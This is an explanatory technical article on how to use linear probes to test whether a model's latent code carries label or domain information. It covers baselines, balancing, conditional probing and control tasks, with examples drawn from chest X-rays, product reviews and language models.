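# Linear probes for label and domain information in a learned latent code: how to run the test and what it shows

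## What a linear probe is and what it is asked to show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a machine-learning model after the model has been trained. Fitting the probe changes only the probe's weights. The model turns each input, such as an X-ray or a product review, into a vector of numbers, and the probe predicts some property of the input from that vector alone. If the predictions are accurate on new examples, the vector carries information about the property. The property may be what the model is meant to predict, such as a diagnosis, or something that should not matter, such as the hospital that took the X-ray.

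### Encoder, latent code and head

Most models of this kind divide into an encoder, which turns an input x into a vector z called the latent code, and a head, which turns z into the model's own prediction. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, writes the encoder as h and the head as c, so the whole model is f(x) = c(h(x)). A deep network computes a vector at every layer. The analyst can choose any of them as the code, and has to say which one when making a claim about it.

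ResNet-50, for example, is an image classifier that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses it as a test case. The input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers. The last block of the network outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, and averaging over the grid gives a latent code of 2,048 numbers. Everything up to that point is the encoder. The head is a single layer that computes one weighted sum of the code for each category and converts the thousand sums into probabilities.

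Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, designed the variational autoencoder for a different purpose, which is to compress inputs and rebuild them without labels in the training data. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every number in the code. Training draws a code at random from these distributions, and a second network, the decoder, learns to rebuild the input from it. A penalty pulls the distributions towards one standard bell curve, which limits how much detail the code can hold about any single input. The plain version has no head because it predicts no label. *DIVA* (Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues, 2019) adds one to a variational autoencoder with three separate codes, one for the class of the image, one for its source and one for whatever remains. The head predicts the class from the class code.

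### Label and domain

Suppose a model takes chest X-rays from two hospitals and predicts whether each patient has pneumonia. The diagnosis is the label y, which the model should predict. The hospital is the domain d, the source or condition an example comes from. Cameras, laboratories, product categories and individual patients can also be domains. Ilse and colleagues follow a formal definition in which a domain is a joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs and labels. Under this definition, the two hospitals are different domains if their images look different, their patients have pneumonia at different rates, or both. The domain is a nuisance when it should not affect the prediction.

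Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a real two-hospital case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% showed pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. A network they trained to identify the hospital from the image was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. In such data, the hospital alone also predicts pneumonia well. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.861. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia, and guessing gives 0.5.

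A model trained on both hospitals together scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and only 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. Zech and colleagues suspected that the network was exploiting the difference in disease rates, so they tested this by resampling the patients. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model did better at those two hospitals than a model trained on equal rates, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that a model can use the hospital to predict pneumonia instead of relying on signs of disease in the lungs. The network that identified the hospital worked on whole images and was separate from the one that made the diagnosis, so it showed only that the hospital can be identified from the X-rays. A probe can test whether the hospital can also be identified from the diagnostic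 model's latent code.

### How the probe turns a code into a probability

Write d = 1 for Mount Sinai and d = 0 for the National Institutes of Health, and let z be a latent code of n numbers. Logistic regression, the usual choice of probe, computes

$$P(d=1\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}},\qquad w\cdot z=w_1z_1+\dots+w_nz_n.$$

Fitting adjusts only the weights w, one for each number in the code, and the offset b to make the true hospitals of the fitting examples as probable as possible. Replacing d with y in the formula gives a probe for pneumonia. For more than two hospitals, the probe computes one weighted sum per hospital, raises e to the power of each sum, and divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. ResNet-50's head has the same form, but it learned its weights together with the encoder, while the probe is fitted afterwards to a fixed code.

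"Linear" refers to the weighted sum. A code of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and the points where w·z + b = 0 form a flat boundary, which is a line if n is two, a plane if n is three, and a hyperplane if n is larger. The probability is one half on the boundary. It rises towards one on one side and falls towards zero on the other, depending only on the point's distance from the boundary. For example, if w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the codes (1.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 2.5) are on the same side of the line and equally far from it, so both give a sum of 1.5 and a probability of about 0.82. A linear probe therefore uses only the code's position along the direction of w, and moving the code at right angles to w doesn't change the probability.

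A linear probe can miss information that a code fully contains. Suppose a code consists of two numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the hospital is Mount Sinai exactly when the two signs agree. The two numbers together determine the hospital, but no straight line separates the Mount Sinai codes from the rest. Alain and Bengio make a related point with a photograph of a lion printed as raw bytes. The bytes contain everything in the picture, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from them. Later layers of a network can make information easier for a probe to read. Those of ResNet-50 cannot contain more information about a photograph than the photograph itself, yet probe error fell from 99% on the input to 31% at the last block. The layers had rearranged the information so that a flat boundary could pick it out.

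### Where the method came from

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two studies from 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio introduced the term "probe" and applied the method to the layers of image classifiers. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to take readings without disturbing it. Their probes mostly predicted the categories the network was trained to predict, but they noted that probes could be used for any other factor.

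A linear probe is also commonly called a "diagnostic classifier", a name that comes from work on language. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained a small network to read arithmetic expressions word by word, brackets included, and give the answer. They wanted to know whether it kept a running total or worked out each bracket separately and stored the result. Each strategy implies a different sequence of intermediate values, so they fitted linear models to predict both sequences from the network's 15 internal numbers. On expressions with nine numerals, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values. They kept the classifier linear because it should "merely read out" what was present and leave complex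 computation to the network.

Linear probes are useful in domain generalization, where researchers train models on some domains in the hope that they will work on others. High accuracy at the training hospitals does not show whether a model relies on features of the lungs or of the hospital, and testing at a new hospital requires labelled data from that hospital. Domain labels are easier to get because, as Ilse and colleagues remark, hospitals usually record the equipment and its settings anyway. Many methods also try to remove the domain from the code, or to confine it to one part, and their designers need to check whether they have succeeded. Ilse and colleagues checked by eye, plotting two-dimensional codes and looking for clusters. A probe gives a numerical measure instead, and works on codes too large to plot.

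Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2019) used plots and probes together in *Semi-supervised Stochastic Multi-Domain Learning using Variational Inference*. Their model classified product reviews as positive or negative (the label) across categories such as music, toys and cameras (the domain). They fitted one logistic regression to predict the label from the latent code and another to predict the domain. Both predicted better than chance, and the label regression beat chance by more than the domain regression did.

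Researchers still use such probes. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) fits logistic regression and two other classifiers to the codes of skin-lesion images to test whether they can tell which of two collections an image came from. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) describes a variant for clinical data that compares the weights of a class probe with those of a domain probe. The two sets of weights were nearly perpendicular, so the class and the domain occupied largely separate directions in the code.

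### Three questions for a probe

A linear probe is used to test whether the code carries the label. The model's own accuracy is not enough to tell, because it depends on both the encoder and the head, and a poor head can predict the wrong label even from a good code. If a newly trained probe succeeds where the model's own head fails, the class information is still in the code and at least part of the fault lies with the head. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) applies this reasoning to federated learning, in which several parties train copies of a model on their own data and average the results.

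A code can carry both the label and the domain. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten large models that turn images of stained tissue into codes for other people to use. Logistic regression on the codes from one of these models, Phikon-v2, predicted the cancer type correctly 83% of the time and the medical centre 99.3% of the time. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and the codes preserved these differences better than they preserved the disease. De Jong and colleagues therefore doubt that the cancer predictions would remain accurate at a new centre. Their concern is reasonable, but a probe score alone cannot confirm it.

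The third use is to look for overfitting, where a model has learned peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. A very high label score can indicate overfitting. Li and colleagues found almost perfect label accuracy when they made the penalty on the code very weak, and took this as a sign that the code had stored the label, which their encoder received as an input during training.

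### Decodable and used

All three questions concern what someone can read from a code. A property is decodable if a stated kind of classifier can predict it from the code better than a stated baseline on held-out examples, meaning examples not used to fit that classifier. The kind of classifier matters because, in the two-sign example above, one that can multiply the two numbers can decode the hospital and a linear one cannot. The baseline matters because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) puts it, probe accuracy means something "only relative to a declared control".

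A property is used if changing the information about it in the code would change the model's own output. This is a claim about the head, and the probe never touches the head. Sevetlidis gives a construction that shows how far apart the two can be. Take any model and append one extra number q(x) to its code. Then extend the head so that it ignores the addition:

$$h^{q}(x)=(h(x),\,q(x)),\qquad c^{q}(u,v)=c(u).$$

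If q(x) is 1 for an X-ray from Mount Sinai and 0 for one from the National Institutes of Health, a probe on the enlarged code can identify the hospital without error, but the diagnoses don't change. Because the two models agree on all inputs, testing their predictions can't reveal that the enlarged code contains the hospital while the original may not. The probe's perfect domain score also gives no information about how the model reaches its diagnoses.

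Information may remain in a code after the model has stopped needing it, because training does not necessarily remove it. Early work often overlooked this difference between containing information and using it. Hupkes and colleagues wrote that high accuracy indicates that the network does compute the information, and Belinkov later observed that such studies had largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. The current view is stricter. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probes as a way to establish that information is present and to audit a model for sensitive information, but not as proof that the model relies on it. In the hospital case, a high domain score is therefore a reason to investigate the diagnostic model further. To learn whether its diagnoses depend on the hospital,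 one has to change the code and see whether the diagnoses change.

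## Choosing the codes and the examples

Before fitting a probe, the analyst decides which numbers to give it, which examples to encode, and how to divide them between fitting and scoring. These decisions can change the score a great deal. In the worst case, a probe predicts the hospital well from a code that contains no information about the hospital beyond what can be inferred from the diagnosis.

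### Which layer and which part of the code

The analyst should probe the vector that the model's head receives to find out what information is available to the head. Probes at earlier layers show where in the network a property becomes easy to read or stops being so. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, fitted a separate probe at every layer of several language models. They gave the models multi-step arithmetic problems, some with a planted wrong intermediate answer, and tested whether a probe could detect the error. At the input layer, the last token's vector gave an AUC of 0.500, no better than guessing. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.98 for every model. That layer was 39% of the way through one model and 64% through another, so no fixed depth would have suited both.

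When an analyst tries many layers, the highest score is partly luck. Goel and colleagues also compared two ways of turning a text into one vector, taking the last token's vector or averaging the vectors of all tokens. For a model with 36 layers and an input layer, that makes 74 candidate codes. Luck hardly matters when the score is 0.98, but it can make a domain score that is really at chance look like a finding. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting the score on another.

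Some models split the code into parts. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, built one with two codes, z₁ and z₂. The head predicts the label from z₁, and z₂ holds the variation in z₁ that the label does not explain. They designed z₁ to be free of domain information, so they probed that code. On photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, logistic regression identified the lighting 96% of the time from the raw pixels and 57% of the time from z₁. Testing z₂ would require a separate probe. The analyst also has to check the encoder's inputs. In this design, the encoder uses the label to compute z₂, so a label probe on z₂ might only recover that input.

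### The mean or a random sample

In a variational autoencoder, a random sample of one number in the code is z = μ + σε, where μ and σ are the encoder's mean and standard deviation and ε is standard normal noise. The analyst can fit the probe to the means or to samples, and this choice can determine the result. Suppose one number has a mean of +0.01 for every scan from hospital A and −0.01 for every scan from hospital B, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The means separate the hospitals perfectly, but the best possible threshold on the samples is right only 50.4% of the time because the noise is a hundred times larger than the signal.

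Numbers with a mean near 0 and a spread near 1 are common, because the training penalty pushes every number that the decoder does not need towards those values. Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, call them passive variables. They fitted logistic regressions to codes of images of simple shapes. The passive variables predicted the image labels no better than chance when theregressions used samples, but better than chance when they used means, and increasingly so as the penalty was strengthened. The effect of passive variables also depends on the scale of the codes. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, found that adding passive variables to a regression barely changed its accuracy on raw means, where they are orders of magnitude smaller than the other variables. Adding them after normalising the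 codes gave small but consistent gains.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning*, compared label scores for handwritten digits using either one sample of each image's code or the code's mean. Their classifier had a hidden layer, so it was not a linear probe. With their least noisy encoder, it scored 97.3% on one sample and 97.9% on the mean. With their noisiest, it scored 89.3% and 96.8%. The noisiest encoder's score was 95.6% when predictions were averaged over 100 samples, and 97.1% when the classifier received both the mean and the spread.

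Louizos and colleagues predicted from samples because they found that "the extra noise helps with invariance". Probing samples is fair if the head also receives samples in use. But anyone with the encoder can compute the means, so a low domain score on samples is weak evidence that the model has removed the domain information. To test that claim, an analyst should give the probe both the mean and the spread.

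### Keeping patients and authors on one side

Held-out scans are a poor test if the probe was fitted on other scans of the same patients. Suppose 40 patients have 50 scans each, each patient attends only one of two hospitals, and the code identifies the patient but has no feature that all patients of one hospital share. If the analyst splits the scans at random, every patient will almost certainly have scans on both sides. A probe with a few thousand weights can assign each patient's cluster of codes to the right hospital, so it will score close to 100% on the held-out scans. On new patients it would score about 50%. The analyst should therefore split by patient, keeping all of a patient's scans on the same side, along with any cropped copies or repeated samples of them. The held-out patients should also be new to the encoder, because its codes for its own training examples may be unusual.

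Text data has the same problem with authors. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders on tweets and then fitted a small neural network, which they call the attacker, to predict facts about the author from the code. Their gender and age data came from 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. They report using 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development, but not how many authors were in each set. If they divided the tweets at random, most authors were in both sets, and some of the attacker's success in predicting gender may have come from recognising individual people.

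Goel and colleagues checked for this kind of leak and found almost none. They had made 1,400 texts from 500 arithmetic problems, so an ordinary split could put versions of one problem in both the training and test sets. Keeping each problem's versions together changed the AUC by at most 0.003. This is probably because each problem came in a correct and a corrupted version, so recognising the problem did not reveal which version it was. A random split can inflate the score much more when a probe predicts the hospital and patients attend only one, because recognising the patient then reveals the hospital.

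A split by person is impossible when the label is the person's identity, as in the photographs that Louizos and colleagues used, because the label probe must be fitted on examples of every person. An analyst could still fit the lighting probe on some people and score it on the others.

### When the label and the domain are correlated

The most serious problem is correlation between label and domain, which a careful split does not fix. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, and 800 of the scans from A show disease but only 200 of those from B do. Take a code that is a single number, 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. It records only disease status, and nothing about the scanner, the staff or the building.

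A probe for the hospital still reaches 80% accuracy on this code. Of the 1,000 diseased scans, 800 come from A, and of the 1,000 healthy ones, 800 come from B. Logistic regression learns a weight of about 2.77 and an offset of about −1.39, so it assigns A a probability of 0.8 for a diseased scan and 0.2 for a healthy one. The probe is therefore right for 1,600 of the 2,000 scans. An analyst who compared this with the 50% expected from guessing would wrongly conclude that the code contains features of the hospital.

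The right comparison is the label-only baseline, the accuracy of someone who knows the label and always names the domain that is most common for it:

$$\text{baseline}=\sum_y P(y)\,\max_d P(d\mid y).$$

In the example, the baseline is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. With the pneumonia rates that Zech and colleagues reported, 34.2% and 1.2%, and equal numbers of scans from each hospital, it would be 66.5%. If a probe can read the diagnosis perfectly from a code in the example, a probe can also identify the hospital with at least 80% accuracy, so an encoder that brought the raw domain score down to 50% would have to lose part of the diagnosis. Louizos and colleagues warn that a correlation between label and domain can let domain information "leak" into a code even when the model's design favours independence between the code and the domain.

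The same problem inflates the label score. If we replace the code with a single number that records only the hospital, a label probe will call every scan from A diseased and every scan from B healthy, and be right 80% of the time without any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues' ranking of patients by hospital alone did well for the same reason. A label score of 80% on these 2,000 scans therefore does not show that the code contains signs of disease.

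### Balancing the examples

The simplest remedy is to give the probe equal numbers of scans for each combination of label and domain. In the example, that means 200 diseased and 200 healthy scans from each hospital. Knowing the diagnosis then doesn't help predict the hospital, or vice versa, so the same set can be used for both probes.

| The code records | Hospital score, all scans | Diagnosis score, all scans | Hospital score, balanced | Diagnosis score, balanced |
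|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the diagnosis | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| only the hospital | 100% | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Elazar and Goldberg balanced their attacker's data for this reason. They skewed the encoder's training data so that, for instance, men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, but they trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets. Otherwise, they explain, it could do well on gender "simply by learning to predict sentiment". The effect of the skew on the encoder was still visible. With a sentiment encoder, the attacker predicted the author's race with 64.5% accuracy when the encoder's training data were balanced and 73.5% when they were skewed, so the encoder had picked up more about race than sentiment alone could convey.

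The fitting examples should be balanced as well as the held-out ones. A probe fitted to skewed data may rely on the diagnosis and underuse real traces of the hospital, and it will then score lower on a balanced test than it could have.

Balancing discards 1,200 of the 2,000 scans, leaving 800. The analyst can instead keep all of them and give each scan from the small groups four times the weight, which gives an effective sample size of about 1,280 by the usual formula for weighted samples. Neither method works if a group is nearly empty. At a pneumonia rate of 1.2%, a thousand scans include 12 cases, and balancing would leave only 48 scans.

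### Fitting the domain probe within each label

The analyst can also fit one hospital probe to the diseased scans and another to the healthy ones. The diagnosis is constant within each group, so it cannot help a probe predict the hospital. This approach uses every scan, but 80% of the diseased scans come from A, so a probe that always answers "A" is right 80% of the time. The score to beat is therefore still 80% accuracy, or an AUC of 0.5.

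Separate probes for each label can find information that a single linear probe misses. In the earlier code of two signs, the hospital is A exactly when the signs agree. If the first sign is the diagnosis and the data are balanced, logistic regression over all scans gives every scan a probability of one half of coming from hospital A. But among the diseased scans, the second sign identifies the hospital without error, and it does the same among the healthy scans with the direction reversed. A pair of within-label probes is therefore a more powerful classifier than one linear probe, and anyone reporting its score should say so.

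The method needs more data as the number of labels grows, because each probe is trained only on examples with one label. With a thousand image categories, most of the probes would have too little data. Coarse labels also cause a problem, both for this method and for balancing by diagnosis, because a code can still predict the domain from differences within a label. If hospital A treats more severe pneumonia than hospital B, a code that contains information about severity will predict the hospital even among scans that show pneumonia.

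### Measuring the gain over the label

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, keep all the examples and measure what the code adds to a baseline. Their baseline was a vector for the word itself, and they asked what a language model's layers add about its grammatical role. For the hospitals, the baseline is the label. One probe receives the label and the code side by side, and another receives the label with zeros in place of the code:

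$$\text{gain}=\mathrm{Perf}([y;z])-\mathrm{Perf}([y;0]).$$

Perf is the performance on held-out examples. Hewitt and colleagues measure it as the average logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the right answer, so the gain is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. For the code that records only the diagnosis, the gain is correctly zero.

Subtracting the label-only baseline from the ordinary domain score can mislead, although it looks simpler. Suppose the code contains a scanner mark that matches the hospital for 70% of scans, whatever the diagnosis, and nothing about the disease. A probe on the code alone is right 70% of the time, ten points below the baseline, so the code seems to add nothing. But for someone who already knows the diagnosis, the mark reduces the average uncertainty about the hospital from 0.722 bits to 0.645, a gain of 0.077 bits. Adding the mark to the diagnosis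 would not improve accuracy, because the diagnosis is the stronger clue and the best guess follows it whenever the two conflict.

Conditioning can also change which layer seems most informative. In the language model RoBERTa, simple subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while the rest persists into later layers. For names and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern.

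Conditional probing needs the true label for every held-out example. A linear probe on [y; z] also gives each label its own offset but uses the same weights on the code for all labels, so it would miss the two-sign code that within-label probes detect. Balancing is easier to explain and harder to get wrong when every combination of label and domain has enough examples, but conditional probing is better when balancing would discard most of the data.

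Gains from different datasets are not directly comparable. A code that identifies the hospital perfectly gains 0.72 bits in the 80/20 example. If the disease rates were 95% and 5%, the label would leave only 0.29 bits to gain, and the same code would seem less than half as informative. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests dividing the gain by the headroom, the gap between what simple inputs already predict and what the full input allows. In Garg's experiment with small networks that pool the results of several studies, shifting the data reduced the conditional gain from 0.58 to 0.31 of the variance in the target. The headroom fell almost in proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the networks' codes still captured about 95% of it, so the gain fell because the data changed, not because the codes got worse.

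Garg also recommends using a series of baselines, each adding information to the last, when no single one is obviously right. For the hospitals, an analyst could start with the diagnosis, then add severity, then the patient's age and sex. The choice of baseline can change how a score should be interpreted. Garg re-examined probes that predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's internal vectors with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 92% to 98%, so the probes' scores do not show that the vectors contain anything about the user beyond what the wording reveals.

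## Fitting the classifier and deciding what counts as above chance

Once the analyst has extracted the codes and balanced the examples, any statistics package can easily fit the probe. It takes more thought to work out what score the same procedure would reach on a code that contained no label or domain information.

### The recipe

The analyst divides the examples into a fitting set, a validation set and a held-out set, perhaps 60%, 20% and 20%, and keeps all of a patient's examples in the same set. To put the numbers in the code on one scale, the analyst computes the mean m_j and standard deviation s_j of each number z_j over the fitting set, then replaces z_j with (z_j − m_j)/s_j in all three sets. Using the fitting set alone for m_j and s_j keeps the held-out examples from influencing the probe.

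For two hospitals, logistic regression then finds the weights w and the offset b that minimise

$$L(w,b)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[d_i\log p_i+(1-d_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where N is the number of fitting examples and p_i is the probe's probability that example i comes from hospital 1. The first part is the log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the right answer. The second part is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty is the reason for rescaling the code. A number that varies little needs a large weight to have any effect, so on raw codes the penalty would suppress it.

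With K domains, each domain k has its own weights and offset, and the loss becomes

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{w_{d_i}\cdot z_i+b_{d_i}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{w_k\cdot z_i+b_k}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert w_k\rVert^2.$$

To choose λ, the analyst fits a probe at each of several values, from 0.0001 to 100 in powers of ten, and keeps the one with the lowest log loss on the validation set. The analyst then scores that probe once on the held-out set. If every candidate were scored there and only the best reported, the result would partly reflect luck. When there are too few examples for three sets, the analyst can use cross-validation, which divides the data into folds and holds out each fold in turn. *Excess Separability*, which uses probes to look for benchmark questions that a language model saw in training, uses cross-validation. It computes the scale and chooses the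 penalty on the training folds only, and repeats the whole procedure with five random divisions of the data.

### Why accuracy on the fitting examples means little

A code of 512 numbers gives a linear probe 513 adjustable numbers, counting the offset. Suppose the analyst has p examples and assigns each to hospital A or B by coin toss. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of the 2^p possible assignments a flat boundary can reproduce without error. If the points are in general position, which here means that no 513 of them lie on one hyperplane, the fraction is

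$$\frac{1}{2^{\,p-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{512}\binom{p-1}{k}.$$

The fraction of labellings that a linear probe can fit equals the chance of getting at most 512 heads in p − 1 fair coin tosses, where p is the number of examples. This fraction is one for up to 513 examples, so the probe can fit any labelling, and one half for 1,026. The large-number approximation in the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives a fraction of about 99% for 950 examples and about 1% for 1,100.

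Perfect separation of 500 fitting scans is therefore no evidence that the code contains information about the hospital. Larger fitting sets reduce the problem slowly. An unpenalised least-squares probe on 512 numbers, fitted to random labels, would still classify about 72% of the fitting examples correctly with 2,000 examples and about 59% with 10,000, but only 50% of new examples. Real codes often vary in fewer directions than they have numbers, which makes the accuracy on fitting examples somewhat lower.

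Separable data also break logistic regression without a penalty. Once a boundary divides the fitting examples perfectly, doubling all the weights always lowers the log loss, so the weights grow without limit unless λ is above zero.

### Which score to report

Suppose the held-out set has 900 scans from hospital A and 100 from hospital B. The table compares three hypothetical probes. Balanced accuracy is the share of each hospital's scans that the probe classifies correctly, averaged over the two hospitals. Log loss is in bits.

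| Probe | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives B a probability of 0.1 for every scan | 90% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| gives B 0.3 for scans from B and 0.1 for scans from A | 90% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| is right for 80% of scans at each hospital, always with 99.9% confidence | 80% | 80% | 0.8 | 1.99 |

The first probe does not use the code and the second ranks every scan from B above every scan from A, but their accuracy is the same. Balanced accuracy is at chance for both, because neither ever gives B a probability above one half. This is the right result for the first probe, but it does not reflect the second probe's perfect ranking. The AUC (often written AUROC) does not depend on a threshold, so it separates the second probe from the first. But it does not measure whether the probabilities are sensible. The third probe has a good AUC but a log loss four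 times that of the first, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

For a domain probe, balanced accuracy and AUC are the easiest scores to interpret. Chance is 1/K for balanced accuracy with K domains, and 0.5 for AUC. Log loss is better for measuring the gain over a baseline. If the AUC is high but the log loss is poor, the probe is probably overconfident and needs a larger λ.

### The majority class, the raw input and the untrained encoder

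The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common domain. Beating it rules out unequal group sizes as the only explanation for the probe's score, and beating the label-only baseline does the same for the diagnosis. Neither baseline uses the encoder, so beating them does not show that the encoder made the hospital easier to predict.

A probe on the raw input tests whether the encoder has made the hospital easier to identify. If logistic regression does as well on the pixels as on the code, it has not. The probe can also do better on the pixels, as it did by a wide margin when Louizos and colleagues predicted lighting.

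The two probes need inputs of similar size for a fair comparison. *Excess Separability* demonstrates this with simulated data in which the model had memorised nothing. When the baseline features grew from 96 numbers to 1,200, the baseline probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, because a probe with more weights needs more examples to find the same difference. A test that compared the best layer with this baseline raised a false alarm 3% of the time with the small feature set and 99% with the large one. ResNet-50's code is about 70 times shorter than its input, so a probe on the code could outperform one on the pixels for that reason alone. One remedy is to compress the raw input to the length of the code first, for instance by principal component analysis on the fitting set.

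An untrained encoder with the same architecture and code length as the trained one, but random weights, avoids the mismatch. Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, used this baseline on data from time projection chambers, gas-filled detectors that record the tracks of charged particles as clouds of points. They compared a ResNet with 21.4 million weights and a PointNet-style network with about 84,000, both of which produce codes of 512 numbers. The probe was a linear support-vector machine, which fits a flat boundary like logistic regression but uses a different loss. The trained encoders had learned an easier task, using data from the same experiment or, for boron, from the oxygen experiment.

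| Probe's task | Majority class | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained | PointNet, untrained | PointNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| magnesium-20: which of three decays | 54.3% | 91.1% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| oxygen-16: how many tracks, in three groups | 48.2% | 60.1% | 70.1% | 80.1% | 83.5% |
| boron-10: three tracks or four | 51.7% | 52.1% | 62.7% | 87.2% | 89.9% |

The untrained columns show that a PointNet with random weights already reached 99.8% on magnesium. Without them, a reader would credit training with the nearly perfect magnesium score. Random weights still mix and pool the input, which can produce useful features. They do not always help, since the untrained ResNet did no better on boron than always predicting the majority class.

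Wheeler and colleagues conclude that architecture contributed more than training in all 16 of their linear comparisons. They measured this by macro-F1, which gives each class a score combining how many of its members the probe finds and how often the probe is right when it names that class, then averages the scores over the classes. On boron, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores only 0.34, while coin tossing would score about 0.5. The untrained ResNet's 0.51 on boron is therefore at chance level, though it looks like a large improvement over 0.34. By accuracy, architecture contributed more in 14 of the 16 comparisons, so the main conclusion still holds.

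Comparing the trained encoder with an untrained one shows how training changed the probe's ability to predict the hospital. If the trained code has a lower domain score, training made the hospital harder for the probe to predict. If the scores are equal, the probe may still predict the hospital well, but training isn't the reason.

### Control tasks

The baselines so far change the probe's input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead kept the input and changed what the probe had to predict. They probed ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A probe could do well by learning to identify the word "walk" and label it a verb, as it usually is, without using any grammatical information in the vector.

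To measure this, they assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. They drew the tags in the proportions of the real ones, then fitted the same kind of probe to the random tags. The tags have to be fixed for each word. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on held-out text and the control would reveal nothing. With fixed tags, a probe succeeds on new sentences to the extent that it can recognise words and memorise their tags. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

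$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points higher on the random ones, so most of its extra capacity was used for memorising. Dropout, a common safeguard that switches off random parts of a network during fitting, did not help, and the network's selectivity with it was 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer and fitting on fewer sentences both worked better. But even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right, so using one does not rule out memorising.

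The two layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. On an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, the probe scored 96.3%, close to its score on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer and on the untrained network rely more on word identity. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang call them "craftspeople", meaning that the results depend on the probe's own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation.

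Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the same word-by-word method to a part-of-speech dataset. Belinkov notes that what to randomise is less clear outside word-level tasks. For X-rays, the nearest equivalent of a word is a patient. An analyst could randomly assign each patient to one of two imaginary hospitals, train the probe on some of each patient's scans and test it on the others. A high score would show that the probe can recognise individuals. If the training and test sets contain different patients, the control score will be about 50% for any probe, so the control adds nothing.

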